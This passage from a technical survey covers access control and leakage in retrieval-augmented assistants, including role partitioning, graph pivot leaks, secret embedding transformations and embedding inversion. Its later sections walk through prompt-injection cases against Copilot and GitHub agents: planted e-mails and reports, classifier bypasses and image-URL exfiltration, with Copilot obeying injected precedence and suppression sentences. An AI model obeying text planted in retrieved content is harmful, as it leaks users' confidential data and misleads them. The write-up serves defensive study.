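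Poor recall can also become a security problem. If the contractor's searches keep returning no results, someone may respond by widening the contractor's permissions or turning the filter off.

### Partitioning by role

Some designs fall between one shared index and a separate index for every user. They group documents by role and store some of them more than once. HoneyBee, one such design, starts with everything in a single partition. It repeatedly takes the largest partition and moves one role at a time into a new one, along with all the documents that role may read. Documents that the remaining roles also need are stored in both partitions. At each step, HoneyBee picks the role whose move saves the most search time per unit of extra storage, and it stops when it reaches a storage limit.

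A role's documents always stay together in one partition. HNSW search time grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of vectors, so searching two partitions of 10,000 vectors usually takes longer than searching one of 20,000.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on a million Wikipedia passages with invented permissions for 1,000 users and 100 roles. They compared each design with a single filtered index at the same recall, 0.95 for the top ten results. The storage figures below are multiples of the single index's storage.

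| Structure of the permissions | Average share a user can read | Storage, one index per role | Storage, one index per combination of roles | Result for HoneyBee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one role per user | 3.6% | 3.5× | 3.5× | 6 times faster with 1.4× storage |
| Random | 5.4% | 3.8× | 74.9× | 1.3 times faster with 1.9× storage |
| Two layers of roles, up to 3 per user | 12.8% | 7.0× | 134× | More than twice as fast with about 3× storage |
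| Two layers of roles, up to 9 per user | 28.5% | 7.0× | 408× | Little to gain, as the single index was already nearly as fast as one index per role |

The paper's introduction gives 27× for indexes by role, which doesn't match the 3.5–7.0× in its results. HoneyBee helps most when each user can read only a small share of the documents and permissions follow an organisation chart. With random permissions, it found few groups of documents that it could separate cleanly. The example company's permissions probably follow an organisation chart too, but years of individual exceptions could make them more random.

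Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, allow a role's documents to be spread over more than one partition. Their program, VEDA, first divides the store into blocks whose chunks are all open to exactly the same roles. The staff handbook would go into a block for staff, contractors and directors, and the board minutes into one for directors and the company secretary. In the datasets they used, 64–87 roles produced 641–757 blocks, far fewer than the number of possible combinations of roles.

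VEDA can then copy a block into a group that a narrower set of roles uses. This takes more storage but adds only vectors that those roles may read. It can also merge two blocks, which takes no extra storage but makes some roles search through forbidden vectors. Han and colleagues measure this impurity with an inflation factor, the size of an index divided by the number of its vectors that the role may read, rounded up. If a role may read 2,500 of the 10,000 vectors in an index, the factor is 4, and a search that would normally keep 100 candidates has to keep 400.

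The retriever first searches the groups that contain only permitted vectors. It then widens its search in a mixed group only if that group might hold a vector closer to the question than the farthest of the k results found so far. Small groups have no HNSW index because comparing the question with each of their vectors is faster.

On three datasets, VEDA was 8.69–42.61 times faster than HoneyBee. A simplified version, EffVEDA, was 8.46–32.59 times faster, and it cut the time to divide one collection of a million vectors from 77–1,339 seconds to 2–4 seconds. The developers ran these comparisons themselves and assumed that every query uses a single role and that all roles search equally often. A director with several roles may be able to read most of the store, and Han and colleagues found that a single filtered index is more efficient for such broad access.

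Both papers measure speed, storage and recall, and assume that filtering works correctly. A partition in either design can contain chunks that some of its users are not allowed to read, so the software still has to check each result. With copies, the company also has more places to update when it withdraws a permission.

| Method | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | Searches contain only permitted chunks | Shared documents need many copies |
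| Pre-filtering or filtering during the search | One copy, and high recall if the index supports it | Can break the paths in an approximate index |
| Post-filtering | Works with any index | Low recall for users with few permissions |
| Partitioning by role | Faster searches for moderate extra storage | Harder to update, and still needs a filter |

A sensible design for the supplier would give each tenant a separate index and filter documents by permission within it. A programming mistake in one tenant's filter would then not expose another tenant's documents.

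### Retrieval that crosses a boundary at a later step

Some systems use vector search results to find more material in a knowledge graph. The graph links entities (people, companies, products, dates) extracted from the documents to every chunk that mentions them. The retriever follows the links from each chunk in the search results to its entities, then collects other chunks that mention the same entities.

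Suppose the company's staff handbook names the letting agent for the Leeds office, and the agent also works for another of the supplier's customers. The vector search correctly returns the handbook. The graph search then goes from the handbook to the letting agent, and from the agent to the other customer's confidential lease. Nothing checks whether the user may see the lease, because the permission filter ran before the graph search began.

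Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, measured how often this happens. Filtered vector search alone never leaked. Adding the unchecked graph search gave the results below. An item is a chunk or an entity. The query violation rate here also counts chunks from the user's own tenant that are above the user's clearance.

| Collection | Query violation rate | Unauthorised items per query | Items in the prompt, without a second check | Items in the prompt, with a second check |
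|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented documents of four companies | 95.4% | 16.0 | 110 | 56 |
| Enron e-mails, divided into five departments | 69.5% | 7.1 | 45 | 25 |
| Annual reports, divided into four industries | 8.5% | 0.4 | 39 | 22 |

Every leak occurred two links away from a permitted chunk, through an entity that belonged to no tenant. The 95.4% violation rate comes from 350 ordinary questions, without planted text or any attempt to reach forbidden data. Thornton had deliberately written some shared names into the invented documents, but 93% of queries still leaked in a separate test without them. The extraction software also picks up dates, sums of money and general terms, which connect unrelated documents. A better encoder raised the violation rate to 99.4% because it found more relevant chunks to start from.

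Rechecking tenant and clearance on everything the graph search returned eliminated the leaks in all three collections, but it also discarded a lot of permitted material. The check removed an average of 54 items per query from the invented documents, of which only 16 were unauthorised, and 17 from the annual reports, of which an average of 0.4 were unauthorised. The rest were mostly entities, which fail the check because they have no tenant label.

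Thornton let the graph search run freely and filtered its results afterwards, but suggests that stopping the search at each unauthorised item would be equally secure and more efficient. But if entities are unlabelled, the search would stop at its first link and miss the permitted chunks beyond it. The paper proposes a better version for future work, in which each entity has a list of the tenants whose documents mention it and the software applies the full check only to chunks.

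In that version, the prompt lists each entity's name and up to three of its relations. A relation extracted from the board minutes could reveal that the Leeds office closes in March even if the minutes stay hidden. *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that graph-based systems leak less original text than ordinary ones but more entities and relations. Each relation therefore needs the permissions of the document it came from.

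### Failures that a correct filter does not prevent

A permission filter works only if users cannot bypass it. In the Red Hat experiment, client-side and server-side checks both stopped every leak. But a user who controls the client can skip its check or call a search function that has none, and the leakage rate then returns to 100%. The check has to run on the server, and the database should accept searches only from that server.

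The server must also check the permissions of the person asking. If the software gives the filter the identity of the assistant's service account, which can read everything, the filter will permit every document and record no violation. The same mistake can occur in a tool that the assistant calls, such as a search of the personnel database. Arceo and Narsing address it by passing the user's authorisation to each tool. In a conversation with several participants, checking one user's permissions isn't enough. To test whether the filter uses the person's identity, the company can ask a question about the board minutes from the contractor's account and from a director's, then compare the chunks in the logs. Identical results would show that the filter isn't using it.

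Permissions also change after indexing. Many systems copy a document's list of readers onto its chunks, because looking up the list in the original file store during every search would be slow. If the company withdraws the contractor's access to a project folder at 9 a.m. and the index updates its copies at midnight, the contractor can still ask the assistant what the files contain during the 15 hours in between. If the update fails and no one notices, the contractor can keep doing so indefinitely.

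Storing roles on the chunks and looking up the user's current roles at each search solves part of this problem. Removing the contractor from a role takes effect at the next question, but a change to the document's own permissions still has to reach every chunk and every copy. Permanent labels, as in Arceo and Narsing's design, are suitable for recording which tenant owns a document but not who may read it. For the most sensitive folders, the software could check permissions in the original file store for the few chunks it is about to put into the prompt.

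Han and colleagues point out that withdrawing a permission by removing a role's vectors from one large graph can break the graph's connections and force a complete rebuild. The company can change the labels at once and let the filter reject the chunks until the rebuild is finished. Text retrieved before the change is harder to deal with, because it may remain in a conversation and go back to the model with every new question. The software would have to recheck the earlier chunks at each turn and remove answers based on any that the user may no longer see.

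Chunks without labels are another danger. They appear when software loses the label while splitting a document, or when somebody imports files through an old script. A rule that blocks only chunks marked as restricted would let them through. A default-deny rule hides them until someone adds a label, and users will notice and report the missing text. A wrong label is worse because it may go unnoticed. Thornton found no leaks with up to 5% of sensitivity labels wrong, but attributes this to the tenant filter, which the test left intact. The contractor and the directors belong to the same tenant, so a wrong label on the board minutes would expose them.

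Even a system that never returns a forbidden chunk can reveal that one exists. In the earlier example with k = 2, the handbook and the minutes ranked first and second for the contractor's question. If the software removes the minutes and doesn't replace them, the contractor sees one source instead of two and can conclude that something hidden ranked above the canteen menu. The contractor might work out which office the hidden document concerns by asking about the closure of each office in turn and counting the sources. The shorter lists in the Red Hat benchmark could give the same kind of clue. The system can avoid giving this clue by filling the empty places with the next permitted chunks, or by searching only permitted chunks from the start.

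Response times can give similar hints. A search that has to continue past many hidden chunks may take longer than one that doesn't. In the Red Hat design, the server rejects a forbidden request without calling the model. This saves money, but it means a refusal arrives in milliseconds while an answer takes seconds. If a request for something that doesn't exist takes a different amount of time from a refusal, the user can tell forbidden items from nonexistent ones. Arceo and Narsing exclude timing and caches from their guarantees, so their figure of zero doesn't cover leaks of this kind.

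## Writing permissions into the vectors themselves

A permission filter does not protect a chunk that is mislabelled or a search that bypasses the filter. Some researchers have tried to build the permission into the stored vectors instead. Each policy, or rule about who may read a set of documents, gets its own secret transformation of the embedding space. A trusted server applies that transformation to the documents' embeddings before sending them to the database, and to the embeddings of questions from people authorised under the policy. The database compares the transformed vectors as usual but does not hold the keys to the transformations. The server still has to identify the user correctly, and a mistake there does as much damage as it would with a filter.

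### Secret rotations

Rotating two vectors in the same way changes their coordinates but not their dot product. Suppose the directors' key turns (x, y, z) into (z, x, y), and the staff key turns it into (y, z, x). The database then stores the board minutes as (0, 1, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0). If a director asks the contractor's question about office closures, (0.8, 0.6, 0), the server sends (0, 0.8, 0.6), which scores 0.80 against the minutes, as before. If the contractor asks it, the server uses the staff key and sends (0.6, 0, 0.8), which scores 0 against the minutes but still scores 0.96 against the staff handbook.

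The canteen menu also scores 0 for the contractor's question, so with k = 2 the minutes could still come second. A rotation lowers the scores of forbidden documents but doesn't guarantee that they rank too low to be retrieved. It works better in practice because real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions. With d dimensions, scores between vectors randomly rotated under different policies are typically around 1/√d in size, or 0.05 for an encoder with 384 dimensions.

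*Trans-RAG* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) combines a rotation with a secret shuffle of the coordinates, a little noise and a mild nonlinear function, and applies the sequence three times. In a test with ten organisations, the average angle between different organisations' vectors rose from 58.33° to 89.90°, and 99.81% of pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.1. Search quality fell by 3.5%. The transformation added about a tenth of a second per query for encoders of ordinary size, whereas computing the similarities on encrypted numbers took about ten hours per query with only 10,000 documents.

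Any two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space would be about 90° apart, so an angle near 90° shows that the organisations' vectors no longer match each other, but not that the transformation is hard to work out. Liu and colleagues argue that nobody can reverse it without the key, partly because the nonlinear function, tanh(βx)/β, flattens large values and so destroys information. With their setting of β = 0.1, however, the function is almost a straight line, and it turns a coordinate of 1, the largest a vector of length 1 can have, into 0.997.

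Distance-comparison-preserving encryption comes from cryptography and was not designed for access control. It scales and shuffles each vector, then adds random noise small enough that the database can still usually determine which of two stored vectors is closer to a query. Giving each policy its own key separates the policies much as rotations do.

### Policy coordinates

Adding extra coordinates to each vector can turn probable separation into a guarantee. Each policy p gets an anchor a_p, a vector of length 1 in the extra coordinates, at right angles to the anchors of all other policies. In the simplest version, each policy has one coordinate of its own, which is M for that policy's documents and 0 for everyone else's. With R_p as the policy's rotation, the vector for an embedding e becomes

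u_p(e) = [R_p e ; M a_p]

where the semicolon joins the two lists of numbers. Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, derive how large M has to be. For a query embedding q, the dot products are

same policy: q · e + M²

different policies: (R_p q) · (R_p′ e) + 0

The rotation drops out of the first line because it preserves dot products, and the anchors contribute nothing to the second because they are at right angles. Every vector now has a squared length of 1 + M², so cosine similarity divides both lines by 1 + M² and leaves the order unchanged. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 lies between −1 and 1. A same-policy pair therefore scores at least M² − 1 before the division, and a cross-policy pair at most 1. Every same-policy document ranks ahead of every other document if M² − 1 > 1, which means

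M² > 2

The table applies M² = 3 to the contractor's question, with one rotation shared by all policies.

| Chunk | Policy | Original score | Score with anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | Staff | 0.96 | (0.96 + 3) / 4 = 0.99 |
| Canteen menu | Staff | 0 | (0 + 3) / 4 = 0.75 |
| Board minutes | Directors | 0.80 | (0.80 + 0) / 4 = 0.20 |

The minutes fall from second place to last. But with k = 3 the retriever would still return them, because it returns three documents and the store holds only two staff documents. The server therefore also needs a minimum score. With M² = 3, same-policy pairs score at least 0.5 and cross-policy pairs at most 0.25, whatever the documents contain, so a minimum of 0.4 would separate them. The derivation leaves out added noise, which would narrow this gap.

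Making M enormous causes a different problem. Nouyep and colleagues tested a published program that sets M to a billion and is intended for databases that rank by straight-line distance. In a database that uses cosine similarity, the difference between 0.96 and 0.80 shrinks to about 10⁻¹⁹, too small for ordinary computer arithmetic to register. The share of relevant documents found in the top ten fell to 2%. Isolation between policies remained perfect, so testing only for leaks would not have revealed the problem.

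Documents shared across policies also require extra storage or extra searches. If users under several policies can read the staff handbook, the server must either store a differently transformed copy for each policy or give the handbook its own policy and search that separately. With permissions as varied as those in Han and colleagues' datasets, a director who could read most of the store might need hundreds of searches per question.

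### Isolation without secrecy

Nouyep and colleagues tested whether these methods do more than separate search results. They used public code for three methods: Trans-RAG, an anchor method, and distance-comparison-preserving encryption. They also combined the first two. The encoders had 384, 768 and 1,024 dimensions. For the isolation test, they divided 3,600 medical documents equally among nine policies.

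Without any access control, every query returned at least one unauthorised document, and about 86% of the returned chunks were unauthorised. With any of the transformations, no query returned any unauthorised chunks. The share of relevant permitted text in the top ten rose from 0.28 to 0.44, the same as with a correct pre-filter.

The other three tests asked whether an attacker could recover the original embeddings, construct a query for a forbidden policy, or tell which stored vectors belong to the same policy. For the first two, the attacker has aligned pairs, each consisting of an original embedding and the transformed vector stored for it. If the columns of E are the original embeddings and those of V the stored vectors, the best linear estimate of the transformation is

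R̂ = V E⁺

where E⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, a standard calculation for fitting by least squares. In the three-dimensional example, three independent pairs reveal the directors' rotation exactly. The attacker can then undo it for every document under that policy, including those the attacker has never seen.

Even for an encoder with 1,024 dimensions, 400 or fewer pairs were enough, because real embeddings vary mostly in relatively few directions. For the three encoders, 159, 182 and 291 directions accounted for 90% of the variation. The table gives the number of pairs for each encoder, from the smallest to the largest.

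| Method | Pairs to recover embeddings | Pairs to forge queries | Match of forged queries at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trans-RAG | 300 / 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 / 1,800 | 84–90% |
| Anchors with a shared rotation | 300 / 200 / 300 | 300 / 200 / 300 | 98–100% |
| Distance-comparison-preserving encryption | 300 / 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 / 1,200 | 90–91% |
| Trans-RAG combined with anchors | 200 / 200 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 / 1,800 | 84–90% |

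The attack counts as successful if searches using the estimated transformation share at least 80% of their top ten results with searches using the true one. The attacker doesn't recover the original vectors exactly. Trans-RAG's noise limited the match for recovered embeddings to 86–93%, so with a 90% threshold the attack would have failed for two of the three encoders. The pair counts are also rough, because they come from a single sample and the tests varied the number of pairs in steps of at least 100.

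Even so, the secret transformation seems to add almost no protection. The same estimator needed 300 pairs to reproduce searches on the smallest encoder's vectors even without the transformation.

Forging a query is harder when each policy has its own rotation, and the difficulty grows with the number of dimensions. If the policies share a rotation, a user can learn it from pairs under their own policy and then needs only one pair from the forbidden policy to find its anchor.

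Grouping the stored vectors by policy requires no pairs. Nouyep and colleagues ran k-means on the vectors alone and compared the clusters with the true policies. On an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the clusters scored 0.97–1.00 for the transformed stores and about 0.001 for the untransformed one. Ordinary embeddings all lie around a common average, and each secret transformation shifts that average to a different place. From the clusters, an operator could see how many documents each policy covers and notice when that number suddenly grows. This is no worse than an ordinary filter whose labels the operator can read, but it matters to a company that chose transformed vectors to hide those labels.

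### Where the pairs would come from

The recovery and forgery results depend on strong assumptions. The attacker is a legitimate user who colludes with the database operator to get pairs from a policy that doesn't cover the attacker. To compute the original embedding in each pair, the attacker must already know the text of a few hundred documents under that policy. For forgery, the attacker must also be able to submit their own vector to the database without going through the trusted server.

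The first assumption is easier to satisfy at the example company because its assistant indexes incoming e-mail. A dishonest operator could send several hundred messages to a director, embed the same text with the public encoder and watch which vectors arrive. This would give the operator aligned pairs without help from any employee. Sending 400 messages is not much work, but Nouyep and colleagues exclude planted documents from their study, so nobody has measured how well this would work.

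Nouyep and colleagues propose that the trusted server authenticate every transformed query, so that the database rejects vectors made elsewhere. This would stop a user from submitting forged queries, but an operator could still search a copy of the data without going through the server. They also suggest changing the keys regularly to limit the number of pairs under any one key. Each change means transforming the whole store again. Liu and colleagues report that a full rebuild took about 7.6 hours for a million documents, which gives some idea of how long this might take. Anyone with pairs collected under an old key could still read backups made under it. Nouyep and colleagues tested neither remedy, and recommend considering cryptographic search when secrecy is the main requirement.

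### From vectors back to text

An attacker who obtains an embedding may be able to turn it back into text. This attack, called embedding inversion, requires the vectors themselves, unlike extraction through ordinary questions. The best-known method, vec2text (2023), uses two neural networks. The first makes a rough guess at the text from the vector. The program then embeds the guess with the original encoder, and the second network corrects the text based on the difference between the two vectors. The program repeats this correction several times.

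The 2023 work recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly in its best setting. Elaasar and Lopes applied the method to newer commercial encoders and found that the results varied greatly with the kind of text. With text-embedding-3-small, the exact-match rate was 14.4% for Wikipedia passages and 9.8% for short pieces of code, compared with the 47.4% already mentioned for health-related instructions. Health questions often follow the same few patterns, which may make them easier to guess. The rate also varied by encoder, and for the same health instructions it was 31.6% with Mistral's commercial encoder and 14.8% with GTR-base, an older open one. These figures come from one training run per encoder, and the experiments don't explain the differences.

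Training the networks for one commercial encoder took about 60 hours on five graphics processors. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) avoids this training with ZSinvert. ZSinvert uses the same kind of beam search as *Adversarial Decoding*, but keeps the partial texts whose embeddings are closest to the stolen vector. It then prompts a language model for sentences similar to the best result and searches again. Inverting the embedding of an Enron e-mail took about 30 seconds on a single processor.

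The reconstructions were ungrammatical, but one revealed that a colleague had been promoted. In a GPT-4 evaluation, 82–92% of them, depending on the encoder, were rated as leaking some information about the original. That standard is easy to meet, and each test used only the first 32 tokens of an e-mail. In a separate test on web passages of 16 to 128 tokens, the word-overlap score stayed around 50 out of 100 regardless of length. Long meeting minutes might therefore leak their subject and some names even if nobody could reconstruct whole paragraphs.

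ZSinvert needs access to the encoder, and Raelijohn and colleagues note that every attack in their comparison needs either that access or some leaked pairs of texts and vectors. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack outside that comparison that needs neither. It trains a network to translate vectors from an unknown encoder into the space of a known one, without using any text embedded by both. The network learns to produce vectors that resemble the known encoder's, keep the same distances from one another as the originals, and can be translated back into the originals. An inversion program can then work on the translated vectors.

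For the best combination of encoders, the translated vectors revealed information about 80% of a sample of 50 e-mails, as rated by GPT-4o. The method needs a large store of vectors from the unknown encoder. The translation landed closest to the correct target 1% of the time with 10,000 vectors, 81% with 50,000 and 92% with a million.

This result weakens the main argument for secret rotations. An attacker can first use k-means to separate the policies, so that each set of vectors has only one rotation, and then treat each set as the output of an unknown encoder. Nouyep and colleagues accept that aligned pairs may not be necessary for learning a transformation, but they didn't test an attack without them. Trans-RAG's noise might make the translation worse, and a policy covering a few thousand chunks would probably be too small for the translation to work.

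### Noise and scaling

Adding random noise to stored vectors used to look like a defence with little downside, because normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per coordinate barely harms search but severely disrupts vec2text. The noise disrupts vec2text because the program compares two noisy vectors when it corrects a guess. For an encoder with 768 dimensions, the noise moves each vector by about 0.28, and the difference between two of them contains about 0.39 of noise, so once the guess is nearly right, the program is mostly correcting for noise.

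*Denoising-Aware Inversion* adds a network that removes much of the noise before the vectors reach vec2text. The attacker can train this network on noisy vectors alone, because the amount of noise is known or easy to estimate. The method's score on BLEU, which measures matching word sequences, was about 154% higher than that of ordinary vec2text trained on noisy vectors. Vec2text does badly on such vectors, so the attacker may still not recover most of the text. Zhang and colleagues found that ZSinvert worked about as well with noise of 0.01 as without it. Noise of 0.1 cut its word score to 30–38 but also made the vectors useless for search.

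Another defence, described in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026), multiplies all vectors by a secret number. If the encoder normally produces vectors of length 1, an attacker can undo this by scaling them back to length 1.

### The same protection as the documents

A company should therefore protect its vector store as well as it protects the documents the store was built from. Zhang and colleagues go further and equate sharing embeddings with an outside service with sharing the text itself. Current inversion attacks don't recover every word, but one correct sentence from the board minutes could still reveal confidential information.

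The database, its backups and any copies developers make for testing should follow the strictest rule that applies to any document in the store. Elaasar and Lopes add that vectors should have the same retention rules as their source documents. If the company deletes the board minutes after seven years but keeps their vectors, it may still hold recoverable text. Deletion has to cover every copy of the vectors, including any the supplier keeps.

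Secret transformations can still be a second barrier between the supplier's customers. If a programming mistake disables the permission filter, a question transformed with one customer's key will mostly fail to match another customer's documents. The supplier should keep the filter, because the transformation alone can't stop somebody who has learned it.

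## Recognising when retrieved text borrows the reader's authority

Permission filters and secret transformations control which documents a query can retrieve, but not what those documents can make the assistant do. In the earlier example, an outsider's e-mail caused the assistant to send out the board minutes. Every permission check worked correctly, because the assistant was searching with the director's rights.

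A filter is enough when the same person writes the instructions and asks the question, as in Arceo and Narsing's 90 injection probes. An investigator can recognise the more dangerous situation by asking who wrote the instruction, whose rights the search used, and who received the result. When the contractor asks about office closures, all three are the contractor. In the e-mail case, the outsider writes the instruction and receives the result, but the search uses the director's rights.

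### Four conditions

The attacker must be able to write text that the assistant will later read. The software must then put this text into the prompt during another user's session, which in a RAG system usually happens through retrieval. The model must comply with the instruction in the text. Finally, the result must reach the attacker or take effect through some channel, such as a payment, a public comment or a web address that the software opens. *PoisonedRAG*'s retrieval and generation conditions cover only retrieval and compliance, because its attacker wants to change an answer, which requires no further channel.

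If any condition fails, so does the attack. Retrieval and compliance are partly matters of chance, however, and the attacker gets another chance with every question. Suppose a planted e-mail enters the prompt for 5% of a director's questions and the model obeys it in 20% of those cases. Each question then has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success in 300 questions is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

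A detector that stops nine attempts in ten would lower the attack's chance of success to 0.1% per question and about 26% over 300 questions. Closing every channel would lower both to zero. The calculation assumes that each question is an independent attempt. A real detector would probably judge the same e-mail the same way each time, but the attacker can send several e-mails with different wording.

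### A junior employee's sentence in a director's answer

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of an attack on a commercial product that requires only an employee with a shared folder. It tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a company's own files and mail, on documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing system. In the paper's example, a saleswoman who wants the directors to pull out of a profitable region writes a false sales report and shares it with them.

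The false report failed by itself because Copilot presented it alongside the genuine one, with links to both, and any director would have noticed the contradiction. When the saleswoman added a plain sentence claiming precedence over all other documents, Copilot used only her report. A request not to cite the report, on privacy grounds, removed the link to it. When a sentence marked the report as confidential, Copilot refused to answer any questions on the subject, although the genuine report was still available.

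The attacker did not need to optimise embeddings. A false sales report is naturally close to questions about sales in embedding space, and the added sentences were fixed phrases that worked anywhere in the document.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues state that the attacker needs no rights over the documents that the attack suppresses, but their experiments tested only attackers who could open all or half of the 500 genuine documents on the subject. With five false documents, Copilot's answer changed after 336 seconds when the attacker could open all the genuine documents and after 587 seconds when the attacker could open half. The difference is odd, since what the attacker can read shouldn't affect a director's search, and the paper doesn't explain it.

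The paper also reports how long the attacks took but not their success rates, so it doesn't show how often a given sentence worked. One of its dialogues combines the false report's downward trend with the genuine report's revenue figures, so the dialogues may be illustrations rather than logs.

Copilot searches an index of the files, and the index takes time to update. After the team deleted a false document, its content stayed in Copilot's answers for about 42 seconds, compared with about 164 seconds for a genuine document. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* cites the survival of a deleted confidential document as its example of confused-deputy behaviour, but the suppression attacks are a better example because one employee's sentence controls what the assistant shows another. Someone who reads a stale copy is using their own account, and the fault is an outdated index, like the midnight update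 that left the contractor with access for 15 hours.

False information can also remain in the store after its source file is deleted. A director might paste the false figures from the saleswoman's report into a new planning document, which Copilot then indexes under the director's name. If the saleswoman deletes her report, the figures are still in the store, now attributed to a more trusted author.

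### How a stranger's text enters the prompt

Later cases began with someone outside the organisation. Aim Security, an AI security firm, found EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025 and published it that June. The same researchers disclosed ReLeak, a set of three more Copilot flaws, in December 2026, after the network-security company Cato Networks had bought their firm. Noma Security disclosed GitLost in July 2026. It concerned Agentic Workflows, a feature of the code-hosting service GitHub in which a language model responds to events such as new requests.

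Attackers could easily get write access in all three cases. EchoLeak and ReLeak required one e-mail to an employee, and GitLost required an issue, which is a request or fault report that outsiders can post on a public project.

The published account of EchoLeak is the only one of the three to discuss vector space. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, starts from the same problem as the research on corpus poisoning. A single message has a single embedding, so only a narrow range of questions will retrieve it. The team considered sending many e-mails but chose one long e-mail that the software would split into chunks, each with its own embedding.

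They also considered altering the characters in each copy of the instruction. A language model can still read a text in which digits and symbols replace some letters, but the text's embedding may move a long way. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, which is lower than the similarity between a phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science. But the team didn't know which encoder Copilot used, or even whether it used vectors, so they couldn't calculate which alterations would spread the chunks evenly.

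They settled for a much simpler method, repeating the instruction under ordinary headings about personnel matters, such as leave and the induction of new staff. Copilot then retrieved the e-mail for questions on various topics, although Ravia gives no retrieval rate. They had divided the likely questions into groups by hand and written a passage for each, whereas Zhong and colleagues used k-means to form the groups in their experiments.

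CleanBase, which detects groups of similar documents, might flag such an e-mail because its parts share most of their text. The character alterations that Ravia describes would make the e-mail harder to detect, since a similarity of 0.7 is below the threshold of 0.85 in the earlier example. Nobody seems to have tested CleanBase on such an e-mail, with or without the alterations.

In GitLost, the workflow ran when somebody assigned an issue, according to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026). That event delivered the attacker's text to the model without a similarity search, so a better encoder or a screened vector store would not have helped.

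In ReLeak, Copilot read the e-mail while handling a normal request, such as an employee asking for help with their inbox, the example given in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*. Such a request can retrieve a message because it is new, whatever its embedding. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers used AI agents to generate and test the wording. Neither account mentions optimised embeddings.

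The researchers call EchoLeak and ReLeak "zero-click", meaning that the victim doesn't have to open the e-mail or follow a link. The victim still has to use Copilot in a way that brings the message into the prompt, so an employee who never asks it anything would have been safe from the attack chains they describe.

### Why the models complied

Microsoft's classifiers were meant to stop injected instructions before they reached the model, but Ravia's team got past them by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. A year later, Copilot refused ReLeak's direct instruction but followed the same demand when the e-mail presented it as a business requirement for completing the user's task. In GitLost, the issue was written to look like a request from a sales executive. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that adding one ordinary word made the model comply with a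 request that the guardrails should have stopped.

These texts were readable business prose, so a perplexity filter would have had little to detect. A classifier trained on obvious attacks has a similar problem, because real e-mails are full of instructions to their recipients. A filter strict enough to catch every disguised attack would also remove many legitimate messages. Ravia therefore considers detection inherently difficult, though not impossible.

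Telling the model to ignore all instructions in retrieved text would also break some legitimate uses. RoyChowdhury and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks for a summary that follows the company's guide to writing summaries. The model can do this only by obeying a retrieved document. The guide is acceptable because the user chose to rely on it and the company trusts its author, and neither fact is visible in its wording.

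### How the data got out

Copilot can answer only people inside the organisation, so the EchoLeak attack used an image to get the stolen text out. It made the model include an image in its answer, with the secret in the image's web address. A browser loads images automatically, and it sends the secret in its request to whoever runs the server at that address.

Microsoft had two barriers against this. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but it missed some less common ways of writing them. The web page also had a content security policy, a browser rule that allowed images only from approved sites. But some approved Microsoft services would fetch an outside address when asked, so the browser could contact only an approved site while that site passed the secret on. The team first found such a service in SharePoint, which required the victim to accept an invitation, and then one in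 Teams, which required no action from the victim.

ReLeak had three channels:

- Copilot put the secret into an image address, and Bing, Microsoft's search engine, fetched it. TechRadar names Teams as the service, but Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* both name Bing. TechRadar may have confused it with EchoLeak.
- Copilot created a document containing an address with the secret in it. A Microsoft background service later opened the address while processing the file. According to Punto Informatico, this could happen after the conversation had ended.
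- Copilot ran program code that sent the secret out directly, although Microsoft's documentation described the environment for running code as cut off from the internet.

GitLost leaked data through a more ordinary channel. The workflow was supposed to reply to issues in public, and it posted the contents of a private file in its reply. Checking for suspicious web addresses would not have stopped the leak.

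The attacks also differ in how much information they could reach. In Ravia's account, EchoLeak could leak whatever was already in the model's context, including the conversation so far and any documents Copilot had retrieved. A director's board minutes would be at risk only if something had brought them into the same conversation as the e-mail. ReLeak's instructions could make Copilot search for further information that the employee was allowed to read. An assistant that can start new searches therefore lets the attacker choose which documents to look for, while one that searches once per question limits the attacker to what the user's own questions retrieve.

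In GitLost, the model borrowed the workflow's authority, and no reader was involved. Cross (2026), in *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub*, describes a workflow with permanent read access to every project in the organisation, public and private. The case resembles Hardy's compiler, which used its own licence to carry out a user's request. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* blames much of the leak on this broad access, which went against GitHub's advice to grant as few permissions as possible. If the workflow had been able to read only the public project, it would have had no private file to post, whatever instructions its model followed.

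### When the instruction arrives by link

The SearchLeak attack, from June 2026, looks almost the same to the victim but works without any planted text. *SearchLeak* (2026), by Varonis, the security firm that found the attack, describes a link to Copilot's search page on Microsoft's website. The link contained a search request, as links to search pages often do, and Copilot treated the request as an instruction. When an employee clicked the link, Copilot searched their mailbox, took the title of an e-mail and put it into an image address.

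Microsoft's software turned such images into harmless text, but only after Copilot had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so by then it had already requested the image. The request went to Bing, which was on the approved list and fetched the attacker's address. Losing an e-mail title can be serious because titles often contain the security codes that people use to log in.

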